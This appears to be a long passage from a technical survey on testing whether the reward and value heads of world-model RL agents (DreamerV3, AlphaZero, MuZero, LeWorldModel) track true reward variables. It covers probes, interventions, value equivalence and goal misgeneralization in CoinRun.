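*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a more cautious test on an agent that plays Craftax and is not a Dreamer-type model. Probes predicted the agent's current goal with high accuracy, but so did baseline probes, because the observation and inventory often make the best next step obvious. Steering the agent along the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals. The investigators concluded that the agent does not reason using linear representations of these goals.

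*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda, 2025) looks for small subnetworks that store memories and act on them. The authors report that as little as 0.16% of the parameters was enough to retain full task performance, and that weight edits based on these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. These edits are much stronger evidence than a probe score that the agent uses the stored information, but they test only its behaviour. A trained Dreamer agent acts without using its reward head, so an edit can succeed without changing any predicted reward.

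### A direct test of the reward head

Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, tested DreamerV3's reward head to find out which part of the agent forgets old tasks. The agent learned four tasks in sequence in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where it usually has to reach a goal square. The world model kept training on stored experience from every task, but the agent's average return on the second task, SimpleCrossing, ended at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, all below the pass mark of 0.6.

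Nijjer measured how well the reward head separates success from ordinary steps, and how much of that separation survives later training:

$$D=\overline{\hat r}_{\text{success}}-\overline{\hat r}_{\text{zero reward}},\qquad R=\frac{D_{\text{final}}}{D_{\text{when learned}}}$$

The bars denote averages of the predicted reward over steps that ended in success and steps that earned nothing. Nijjer had predicted that the reward head would forget some tasks, but $R$ for SimpleCrossing was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01. The separation also held on episodes the agent collected after its policy had deteriorated, with a $D$ of 0.87 compared with 0.90 on selected episodes. The head predicted no false rewards in the failed episodes.

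These tests used posterior latents, but a further experiment suggests that the predictions were also accurate enough to be useful in imagined rollouts. Nijjer froze the world model and trained the policy on SimpleCrossing using only imagined rollouts. Dreamer's usual training method did not restore the skill in any of the three runs, but imitating the quarter of rollouts that the frozen reward and value heads rated highest restored it in all three. If those ratings had been poor, imitation should have failed as well.

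However, accurate predictions at real steps did not guarantee good ratings. In LavaGap, where touching lava ends the episode, 99.7% of the imagined rollouts ended before the 15-step horizon. The first scoring rule kept adding predictions for steps after the imagined episode had ended, and the agent's performance on that task was unstable until Nijjer corrected the rule. The world model had predicted the endings well, so the error was in how the agent combined the model's outputs.

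In Nijjer's results, the encoding of old tasks shifted during later training, but the reward head kept working because it trained along with the latents. A fitted probe's weights are fixed, so a probe from an early checkpoint may fail on a later one that still encodes the variable. Researchers who compare checkpoints therefore need to refit the probe for each one.

The test covers small grid worlds and three runs. $D$ also does not identify which variable the predictions depend on. In MiniGrid's standard SimpleCrossing, the goal square is always in the corner opposite the start, so a head that responded to that corner and ignored the goal square would get the same $D$, both when the agent learned the task and at the end of training.

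## Results on AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero has no reward head, so probing studies of its network concern the value head and the choice of moves. MuZero has a reward head in the Atari games, but researchers have examined MuZero far less closely than AlphaZero. They have visualised and decoded its latent states, but almost no work appears to address which variables its predicted reward depends on.

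### Chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

McGrath and colleagues randomly sampled positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. They fitted linear probes with an L1 penalty at each of the network's 20 layers and at many checkpoints over a million training steps. They used the same positions at every checkpoint, so a change in a probe's score had to come from the network and not from a change in the style of play. For a numerical concept, they used 100,000 positions to fit each probe, 30,000 to set its penalty and 30,000 to test it. Positions from the same game could fall in both the training and test sets, but with an average of 1.6 positions per game, few test positions can have had a close neighbour in the training set.

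The baselines were a probe on the raw input, a probe on the untrained network, and a probe fitted to random numbers. The last scored zero everywhere, but it has the same weakness as shuffled labels.

Most scores stayed low until about step 32,000 and then rose quickly. In the trained network they typically climbed over the first ten layers and levelled off, but several concepts that bear on the result of the game behaved differently:

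| Concept | Linear probe's score |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall evaluation | Above 0.75 after ten layers, from step 64,000 on |
| One player's piece count | High everywhere, including the raw input |
| Difference in piece counts | Low before training, then rises with depth |
| Stockfish's material score | Falls in later layers after about step 100,000 |
| Threats; imbalance | Peak in an early layer, then drop sharply |
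| Opponent can checkmate in one move | Rises through the whole network |

Before training, the probe scores low on the difference in piece counts, even though an unpenalised linear probe could compute it perfectly. The input has a 0 or 1 for every kind of piece on every square, so the difference is an exact weighted sum of input entries. McGrath and colleagues attribute the low score to the penalty, which forces the probe to use few entries. One player's count is probably easier because it falls steadily as the game goes on, so a handful of squares gives a fair estimate. The rising score therefore shows that the network concentrates the difference into fewer activations, not that training made it linearly decodable.

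The value head receives only the last layer, so the drops in later layers are particularly relevant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses threats and imbalance in intermediate computations, then either discards them or encodes them nonlinearly. A linear probe can't distinguish these explanations, and the difference matters because the value head is nonlinear and could still use information encoded that way. It combines the channels on each square, sets negative results to zero, and passes a weighted sum through a tanh function, which keeps the output between $-1$ and 1. As with Dreamer's reward head, a probe with the same architecture as the value head would be a better test.

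McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation made its most extreme errors at layer 10. In 12 of them the probe was more favourable to White than Stockfish was, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network needs to look ahead a little. A probe can therefore score poorly because Stockfish's evaluation is a poor guide to the likely result, rather than because AlphaZero's network lacks information.

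### Regressing the value head's output on chess concepts

To relate these concepts to the value head, McGrath and colleagues fitted a second model, which does not use the network's activations at all:

$$\hat v(s)=\tanh\big(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf c(s)+b\big)$$

Here $s$ is the position, $\mathbf c(s)$ is a list of concept values computed directly from it, and the weights $\mathbf w$ make $\hat v(s)$ as close as possible to the value head's output. When the list contained only differences in piece counts, the weights approached the conventional values of the chess pieces by about step 128,000.

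They then used six of Stockfish's scores, each scaled by its standard deviation. In the published version, which averages over three training runs, material and space had weights significantly different from zero by step 2,000. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after step 8,000 and substantial from step 32,000. Imbalance had almost no weight, which is consistent with the failure to decode it from the last layer. The 2021 preprint reports that material starts to matter later, at step 16,000, and describes space as a minor concept that emerges late. Material comes before king safety and mobility in both versions, but the timing of space is evidently not robust.

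Games between checkpoints support the same conclusion. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the paper, reviewed a sample of them before he saw the other results. The network from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. The network from step 64,000 beat its predecessor by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws, and he thought the main difference was its understanding of king safety. However, this is evidence about the agent's play, which also depends on the policy head and the search.

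The regression weights describe which positions the value head rates highly, but they cannot show that the head uses material. The regression uses only the concept values and the head's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs would get the same regression weights even if they computed those outputs differently. Any network that predicted results perfectly would get the weights that best relate material, mobility and the other concepts to the expected result.

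Like the activation patterns described earlier, the weights can reflect the wrong concept when concepts are correlated. Fitting six concepts together protects only against confusion among those six. For example, McGrath and colleagues left passed pawns out of this regression, although Stockfish scores them too. If the head responded to passed pawns, part of their effect could appear in the weight on material.

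Settling this question would require an intervention, which McGrath and colleagues explain is difficult in chess. If a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so one can't change whether the opponent can capture the queen without also changing other features of the position. Editing the activations avoids this problem but may produce a state unlike any the network normally computes. The interchange tests described earlier would be a reasonable compromise.

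Similar probe results also don't guarantee similar outputs. McGrath and colleagues found that concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run. But when they compared four runs on the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, two policy heads gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and gave a higher probability to a different reply. Experts regard the two replies as about equally good, so this difference may have little to do with the value head.

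### Testing representation and use separately in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with tests of play to study an AlphaZero agent for Hex. In this game, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Hex players learn to recognise patterns such as the "bridge", in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other and the pieces still connect.

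For each of nine patterns, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and fitted linear probes at every layer. As a control, they kept the same labels but rearranged the cells of every board with one fixed random permutation. The rearranged boards contain the same information, but the network has never learned their geometry. They call the difference in accuracy "selectivity", after Hewitt and Liang, who used random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. Because the labels here aren't random, the difference instead reflects how much the network's familiarity with real boards helps the probe.

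To test whether the agent used the patterns, they built 100 boards for each pattern on which the agent would lose unless it answered the opponent's moves correctly. By the end of training, the agent passed these tests for all the patterns that help a player connect, and the probes also detected those patterns. The probes did best in the last layers when a pattern could win the game immediately, and in the middle layers when it was only useful later.

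More surprisingly, play improved before the probe scores did. Lovering and colleagues think this is because the tree search finds the right moves first, and the network then learns them by training to imitate the search. An agent can therefore pass a test of whether it uses a pattern even when its network barely encodes that pattern, so testing the network requires switching the search off. When Lovering and colleagues tested the policy head separately, it began to pass later than the full agent.

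They also tested "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. A good player never wastes a move on one, but the trained agent did so in 25% of the tests, and probes for these cells scored lower than probes for useful patterns. This makes sense for an agent rewarded only for winning, because a wasted move doesn't change its reward if the game is already decided. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to encode which cells are dead.

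The study gives stronger evidence than probing alone that the agent uses the patterns, but Lovering and colleagues point out that they didn't check whether the agent goes wrong on the same boards where its network fails to encode the pattern. Every test of a useful pattern also involved an opponent about to complete a winning chain, so a general habit of blocking such chains might have been enough to pass. The study didn't examine the value head.

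### More recent work on chess networks

Later studies have gone further with interventions, mostly on networks that choose moves. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Adam Karvonen showed in 2024 that a network trained only on lists of moves represents the board and uses that representation in its computations, and Jenner and colleagues found a look-ahead computation in Leela Chess Zero, an open engine similar to AlphaZero. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses Jenner and colleagues' version of Leela's policy network, which they fine-tuned to take only the current board instead of a history of boards. This makes matched pairs much easier to construct, because researchers can change a position without inventing a plausible history for it.

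*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) has a particularly good control for steering. It measures how many chess puzzles a network solves when its activations are pushed along a concept's direction. It chooses the strength of the push on a random half of the puzzles, scores it on the other half, and averages the results over 200 such splits. Without the split, trying many strengths and reporting the best could make almost any direction look useful by luck. The paper also puts 50 random directions through the same procedure for comparison. The same protocol would work for a value or reward head, with the change in the head's prediction as the score.

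Two newer papers could also help in choosing variables and data. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) probes a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The shuffling breaks many of the usual correlations between where a piece stands and how useful it is, much as moving the coin away from the wall does. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. This matters for the value head because the head reads the last of the later layers, and McGrath and colleagues couldn't explain most of the patterns that their unsupervised analysis found in those layers.

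### Why MuZero's latent state may omit a reward variable

A missing variable is harder to interpret in MuZero than in Dreamer, because MuZero doesn't have to reconstruct its observations. The relevant theory is value equivalence, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from the Bellman operator, the calculation that looks one step ahead under a policy $\pi$:

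$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big]$$

Here $A$ is the action that the policy picks, $S'$ is the next state, and $v$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and functions, if this calculation gives the same answer with the model as with the environment. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the model give each policy in the set its correct value in every state. Grimm and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training minimises an upper bound on the error under this second definition.

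Suppose an agent stands at a junction, where going left or right ends the episode. Going left always earns 1. Going right earns 0.5 if there is a coin in the right-hand room and nothing if the room is empty.

| | Coin in the room | Empty room |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for going left | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for going right | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value if the agent always goes left | 1 | 1 |
| Value if it goes right one time in five | 0.9 | 0.8 |

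The coin is a reward variable because it changes the reward for going right. But an agent that always goes left gets the same rewards in both states, and its best action is the same in both, so its model can map them to the same latent state. A probe for the coin would then do no better than chance, even though the agent plays perfectly. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that a properly value-equivalent model can omit any part of the environment's state that doesn't affect the value of any policy in the set.

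If the set also includes a policy that sometimes goes right, the values differ and the model has to distinguish the two states. The 2020 paper calculates how quickly such additions restrict the model when the rewards are known. An environment with ten states and two actions has 180 free transition probabilities. With policies that cover both actions and five linearly independent functions, a value-equivalent model has at most 100 degrees of freedom left, and with ten functions it has none. So the theory guarantees that the model describes the environment completely only if it matches as many independent functions as there are states. Vakalis's result that a single reward-like target adds only one direction to the latent state is consistent with this.

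A small model that leaves out irrelevant details can devote its capacity to what matters for planning. When Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models, those trained for value equivalence led to better policies than those trained to predict the next state. MuZero has to match more than a single value, because it also learns to predict policies and, in Atari, represents value as a distribution over many bins.

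Whether the missing coin is a fault depends on what the model is for. The shared latent state gives the same predicted reward for going right in both states, so at least one of the two predictions is off by 0.25 or more. This error doesn't matter while the agent goes left, but it would matter if someone used the reward head to evaluate a different policy. It could also mislead the agent. If the model never trained on going right, it could predict a reward of 5 there, and the search might then try going right.

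If present and future rewards depend on two variables only through their sum, a latent state that records only the sum loses nothing that matters for reward under any policy.

Correct values also don't guarantee correct rewards. Suppose the environment gives a reward of 0 on the first step and 1 on the second, with a discount factor of 0.9. The two states then have values of 0.9 and 1. A model would match both values if it gave a reward of 0.9 in the first state and then ended the episode, but gave a reward of 1 to an agent that started in the second state. This model is properly value equivalent, but its reward for the first step is wrong. In Atari, MuZero's reward loss discourages such errors on the transitions it trains on. In the board games, where MuZero has no reward loss, the theory concerns only the value and policy outputs.

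### Unfamiliar policies and imagined latents

The junction example raises the question of how well MuZero's model evaluates policies unlike those it trained on. He, Moerland and Oliehoek found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that the model generalises poorly to such policies, which limits how much planning with it can improve on the agent's existing policy. So a reward head that is accurate on the agent's own play may be much less accurate on the actions the agent avoids, which are often the ones that distinguish a reward variable from its proxy.

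*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examined the geometry of the latent states and found that MuZero tends to place states close together if the agent can easily get from one to the other. This is useful for planning but makes plots of the latent space a poor test for reward variables. A plot might show a lander just above the ground beside a crashed one, because they are a single step apart, even though their rewards differ by 100 and a probe could still separate them.

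De Vries and colleagues also found that the latent states MuZero imagines for a sequence of actions often drift away from those it computes from the real observations. Researchers should therefore test probes on imagined latents too, as with Dreamer. They tried to reduce the drift with two extra training losses, one that pulls imagined latents towards the real ones and one that trains a decoder. Their experiments suggest that these losses can help in tasks with rare rewards.

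### Decoding latent states in five games

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, used the same two ideas to turn latent states back into images. They trained agents on 9-by-9 Go, on Gomoku (in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins) and on the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Their training loss was

$$L=L_{\text{MuZero}}+\lambda_d L_{\text{decoder}}+\lambda_c L_{\text{consistency}}$$

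where the consistency loss pulls imagined latents towards those computed from real observations. They set $\lambda_d=1$ and $\lambda_c=0$ in the board games, and $\lambda_d=25$ and $\lambda_c=1$ in Atari.

The decoder's loss also trained the rest of the model, so the decoder was not a probe. Guei and colleagues note that it had no large overall effect on performance, although the Atari scores varied. The agent scored 359 in Breakout with the decoder and 383 without it, and 4,529 in Ms. Pacman with it and 3,733 without. But similar performance doesn't mean that the latent states are similar, as their variations on Breakout show. With $\lambda_d$ at 15 or below, the decoded images were mostly wrong, and at 25 or above they were much better. The consistency loss also made them clearer. Yet the scores stayed between 331 and 384 across all eight settings, without a clear trend. The extra losses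 largely determined what the decoder could recover, which had little to do with how well the agent played.

The latent state may also contain an object that is missing from the decoded image. In Breakout, the decoder usually failed to draw the ball, even without any imagined steps. But an agent could hardly score 359 without information about the ball, or at least about where to move the paddle, and the policy head gets all its information from the latent state. The decoder probably omits the ball because it covers so few pixels that leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction error. A probe for the ball's position would be a much better test of whether the latent state contains it.

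In the board games, the decoded images stayed accurate for several imagined steps and became blurry by step 20. In Atari, they deteriorated noticeably after five steps, which is as far ahead as the model predicts in training. All the networks also did worse on positions from early in training, which the final agent would rarely reach. This is further evidence that results from an agent's usual play don't carry over to unfamiliar states.

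Gomoku provides the closest thing to evidence about a reward variable, since the reward depends on who gets five in a row first. MuZero's search doesn't detect when a game has ended and often continues past that point. In one search tree, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. Over 500 games, the value predictions stayed accurate for about ten imagined steps beyond the end. The latent state must therefore preserve information about the winner for that long, in a form the value head can use. The experiment doesn't identify which board feature the model used to infer the winner.

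### Why planning can tolerate some errors but not others

Guei and colleagues also asked how MuZero can play so well with an inaccurate model. The search judges a move by the average value of the positions that follow it. If the true value is $\mu$ and the prediction for position $i$ has an error $\delta_i$, the average over $n$ positions is

$$\bar X=\mu+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 imagined steps gave much smaller errors than using a single step, because the errors fluctuated around zero and cancelled out. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the predictions were consistently too high or too low.

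A reward head that relies on a proxy makes this kind of consistent error. If the head in the coin game predicts a reward at every bare wall, every search branch that reaches a wall contains the same mistake, and a larger search will only find more such branches. Guei and colleagues' explanation for MuZero's robustness therefore doesn't extend to proxies. Even in ordinary play, scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the agents used thousands of simulations per move, although the Go and Gomoku agents continued to improve.

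### How little is known about MuZero's reward output

For the three Atari games, Guei and colleagues also compared the predicted reward with the reward the agent received at each step. This comparison is the most direct published evidence on MuZero's reward head, but it measures only the head's accuracy. In Pong, the errors spiked regularly, which they attribute to predictions that were mistimed relative to the actual points.

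Squared error exaggerates timing mistakes. If the agent wins a point and the model predicts it one step late, the squared errors add up to 2, one for the missed point and one for the false one. A model that always predicted zero would have a total error of only 1. But with the discount factor of 0.997 that Guei and colleagues used, the late prediction changes the point's contribution to the value by just 0.3%, while always predicting zero leaves it out entirely. Adding up the predicted and actual rewards over a few steps before comparing them would distinguish late predictions from missing ones.

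None of the three MuZero studies tests which variables the reward prediction depends on, and no other published study seems to. The tools for such a test exist, at least for Breakout, where Anand and colleagues' labels cover the ball and every brick. To make a matched pair like those described earlier, a researcher could take a moment just before the ball hits a brick and erase that brick from all the frames the model receives, then compare the predicted rewards for the same action with and without the brick.

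## Judging whether the reward head tracks environment reward

For each reward variable, the tests show whether a probe can decode it from the latent state, whether editing it changes the predicted reward, and whether the head predicts reward correctly on decoupled states, where the variable and its proxy disagree. No single result is enough on its own, but together they usually suggest what went wrong.

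The researcher needs to decide in advance how small the reward head's error must be for its predictions to count as right. If touching the coin earns 10 points, the requirement could be an average error below 1 point in each of the four combinations of coin and wall contact. A single average over all states would be too lenient, because most states involve neither contact and are easy to predict.

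| Decodable? | Used? | Head accurate on decoupled states? | Likeliest explanation | Next test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The head tracks the variable on these states | Repeat on imagined latents and other training seeds | None |
| Yes | Yes | No | The head also uses a proxy, or gets the size of the reward wrong | Edit the proxy alone; compare predicted and true changes | More varied data |
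| Yes | No | No | The head uses a proxy | Edit the proxy alone | Retrain the head on decoupled states, or restrict its input |
| Yes | No | Yes | The edit missed the copy of the variable that the head uses | Compare the head's predictions on matched pairs | None until the tests agree |
| No | No | No | The latent state lacks the variable | Probe the observations; try a probe as large as the head | Add a prediction target |
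| No | No | Yes | Another proxy gives the right answer on these states | Build states that separate that proxy too | More varied data, if the head then fails |
| No | Yes | Either | The probe is too weak, or the edit changed something else | Use a larger probe; check other variables after the edit | None until the tests agree |

### What each repair can fix

Retraining the head takes less work than other repairs, and it also tests whether the latent state contains enough information to predict reward. The researcher freezes the rest of the world model, fits a new head to latent states from levels with the coin in many places, and tests it on further levels. If the new head predicts reward correctly there, the information was already in the latent state and the old head was at fault. In the two-entry example, refitting the head on states where $g$ and $e$ vary independently would make it output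 $g$. In MuZero, the function that predicts reward also computes the next latent state, so the researcher can retrain only the layers used solely for the reward output.

A new head can't recover information that the latent state has lost. In that case it makes sense to add an output trained to predict the missing variable and let its gradients reach the encoder. Vakalis's hidden coefficient entered the latent state this way, although in one run the added head memorised its training episodes instead. Even when this works, the reward head may keep using the proxy, so the researcher has to repeat the edits.

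Restricting the head's input helps only if the proxy is confined to the part the researcher removes. The researcher can check this by probing the remaining input for the proxy.

Training on more varied data is the most dependable repair. The other repairs leave the proxy as a perfect predictor of reward in the agent's ordinary experience, so a corrected head could start relying on it again if training continues on the original levels. Levels used for any repair can no longer serve as test levels.

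### Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun

The coin game is a simplified version of CoinRun, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses this term for an agent that remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, in contrast to an agent that stops acting sensibly.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall, and then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

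These agents had a policy and a critic but no world model or reward head, so the critic provides the closest evidence. Langosco and colleagues compared its output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no significant difference at any stage. No policy can earn reward at the end of a level without a coin, so the high value there was wrong.

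In a follow-up test, the end wall was permeable. The critic gave its highest values to states just in front of the wall, but the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. Apparently the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. A result for one of an agent's outputs may therefore not hold for another. Even if Dreamer's reward head tracked the coin perfectly, its policy could have learned a different goal.

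Success rates need a baseline here, because coins often lie on the way to the end of the level and an agent can collect them by accident. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage came from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

How much variety an agent needs in training differs between environments. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right of a maze, the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region containing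 the cheese was quite large.

### Why accuracy on training data cannot exclude a proxy

Suppose the coin is away from the wall in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels, and every episode ends when the agent touches it. A head that predicts 10 at the wall and 0 everywhere else is perfect on the other levels. On the levels with a moved coin, it misses the only reward, which adds a squared error of 100. Since each episode contains a single reward of 10, the total sum of squares is also about 100 per episode, so

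$$R^2\approx 1-\alpha$$

The head scores 1 with $\alpha=0$ and about 0.98 with $\alpha=0.02$, a drop that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary prediction error. Measuring the head's error on the moved coins alone would reveal the problem, because the head misses all of them.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a similar result for policies. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the true goal. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the share in deployment, with all other training levels giving no reason to prefer the true goal. If training only finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, then

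$$\alpha\le\varepsilon\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{some such policy is optimal for the proxy and loses more than }\beta C\text{ in deployment}$$

For example, with $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.02$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.5$, a policy could come within 0.02 of the best return in training and lose more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Langosco and colleagues' result with 2% of the coins moved suggests that training often finds a better policy.

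Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on levels chosen to maximise regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze has high regret when the cheese is not in its usual place, so the method generates more of those mazes. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret solution is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for any mixture of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, current versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes failed. The method also needs a simulator that can produce distinguishing levels and a correct reward signal on them.

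The same idea is easier to apply when testing a reward head. You can search for the levels where predicted and actual reward differ most, without estimating the best possible return.

### Good probe scores and poor plans

An agent can also plan badly even when its latent state contains everything the task needs. The clearest evidence comes from the variants of LeWorldModel in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*. Their planner repeatedly samples action sequences, keeps those with the best scores and samples more like them. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between the latent state the sequence is predicted to reach and the latent state of a goal image. The planner uses this distance in place of a reward, even in the one variant that learned to predict reward.

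To measure how well the model's score ranks plans, the study drew 64 random plans for each of 30 pairs of start and goal. It ranked the plans by score and, separately, by how close they came to the goal in the simulator, then computed the rank correlation. The table compares four variants on PushT.

| Extra outputs during training | State probe, $R^2$ | Rank correlation, random plans | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
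| None | 0.90 | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| Action between successive latents | 0.89 | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| Both action outputs, plus reward and value | 0.89 | 0.410 | 71.3% |
| Both action outputs (the second also receives the goal) | 0.90 | 0.412 | 92.7% |

Probe scores for actions varied slightly more than those for the state, but no probe score differed by more than 0.03 between variants. The rank correlation distinguishes the original model from the other three, but it doesn't explain why those three range from 64.0% to 92.7%. The correlation was close to zero for every variant among the plans that remained at the end of the search.

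Each variant had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The models had also trained for only one epoch. After ten epochs, the best variant reached 98.7%, compared with 96% for the original LeWorldModel. The reward and value outputs don't show whether training on reward helps, because their targets used the wrong entries of the simulator's state. Recomputing the reward from the labels would have caught that mistake.

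Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, went further and replaced the planner's score without changing the world model. In the TwoRoom task, an agent moves between two rooms through a door. A linear probe recovered the agent's position from LeWorldModel's latent state with an $R^2$ of 0.992. But the average distance between latent states stopped growing once two positions were about 80 units apart and shrank slightly beyond 120, so moving away from a distant goal could improve a plan's score. The planner reached 26% of goals 100 steps away when it scored plans by latent distance, and 88% when it used the distance between decoded positions.

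A small network trained to predict how many steps separate two frames did better still, at 98%, although its output tracked spatial distance less closely than the decoded positions did. Singh attributes this to the wall. The task depended on travel time, and at equal spatial distance the network predicted 24% more steps for positions in different rooms. The distance between decoded positions does not account for walls.

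The results were different with the weights that LeWorldModel's developers released. The step-predicting network had an average error of 10.4 frames on latent states from real images and 18.0 on imagined ones. Training it on both kinds reduced these errors to 7.4 and 8.2, but the planner still reached only 34% of the distant goals, compared with 70% using decoded positions and 14% with the original score. Retraining a head on imagined latents is therefore worthwhile, but a low average error on them doesn't guarantee good plans. Singh tested one environment, with one training seed per model and 50 episodes per comparison.

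Prediction accuracy is also an unreliable guide. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the reproduction of LeWorldModel that Singh built on, compared three models whose one-step prediction errors differed by up to a factor of seven. More accurate models did better on nearby goals, but on distant goals the two most accurate did worse than random actions. Those two also used longer histories than the third model, which could explain their poor results instead. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) found no correlation between prediction error and success in its experiments on TwoRoom and PushT.

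### Trying to predict collapse from recorded data

The planners in those studies don't use predicted reward, whereas the planner in Smolyanskiy and Shock's LunarLander experiments depends on it. In many of their training runs, the planner's return rose and then collapsed while the model's validation loss kept improving. In one set of eight runs, five collapsed.

Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for a warning sign that would not require running the planner. They took 27 measurements of each model, including its reward error with and without new observations, and summarised each measurement over training in four ways, which gave 108 candidates. They correlated these candidates with the planner's performance across 17 runs.

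With 108 candidates, some will correlate strongly with performance by luck. A permutation test corrects for this by repeatedly shuffling the performance figures among the runs and recording the largest correlation any candidate reaches after each shuffle. None of the candidates passed this test. The most promising, the trend in the error of total predicted reward, had a rank correlation of magnitude 0.82. On 12 new runs, its correlations with the two measures of performance were $-0.17$ and $-0.09$.

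Prediction may still be possible. With only 17 runs, a measurement needed a correlation between 0.76 and 0.88 to pass, depending on the comparison, so the test would have missed a moderate relationship. None of the measurements probed for a named variable or edited one. But the screen did include the obvious checks on a reward head, and they failed to identify the runs that would collapse. Smolyanskiy and Shock conclude that the planner has to be tested in the environment itself.

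As described earlier, the head predicted about $-80$ for crashes on posterior latents but only $-7$ to $-10$ on imagined ones, which shows that a head can look accurate and still guide a planner poorly. The planner multiplies predicted rewards by 0.2, so before discounting, a prediction of $-8$ lowers a plan's score by 1.6 points, while the true $-100$ would lower it by 20. A separate penalty for ending the episode lowers the score by at most another 2.5 points. The planner therefore relied mainly on the shaping reward, which favours slow, upright descents.

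This weakness appeared in all eight runs tested for it, whether or not the planner collapsed, so it can't explain the collapses on its own. Some of the gap could come from timing, as with MuZero's predictions in Pong. If the total predicted reward around the crash is still far too small, the next step is to fit a crash probe to the imagined latents. A successful probe would suggest that the fault is in the reward head, and a failed one that it is in the dynamics predictor.

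### Rollouts that drift towards familiar states

Smolyanskiy and Shock's model underestimated a penalty. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that Dreamer-type models can also overestimate reward. They trained five models on each of four simulated control tasks, with both continuous and categorical versions of $z$, and rolled each model forward 50 steps from 1,000 starting states. They then executed the same actions in the simulator. The predicted rewards were accurate when each prediction started from a latent state that included the latest observation, but systematically too high when the model ran without observations.

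Berger and colleagues think that rollouts drift towards regions of the latent space that were common in training, which tend to be rewarding because a trained agent mostly performs well. Their evidence for the drift is two-dimensional plots, which they describe as observations rather than definitive findings. The errors may also have a simpler cause, since the policy that chose the actions had learned to maximise this model's predicted rewards and so would favour actions whose rewards the model overestimates, even without any drift. DreamerV3 imagines at most 16 steps when training its policy, and many of the errors occur later than that.

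More worryingly, a common warning sign failed. Berger and colleagues trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state and used the networks' disagreement to measure uncertainty. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high and quickly fell to ordinary levels, while the error in the agent's predicted body position kept growing. An imagined latent can therefore look normal and still describe the wrong situation. Latent rollout consistency can detect such errors because it depends on real observations.

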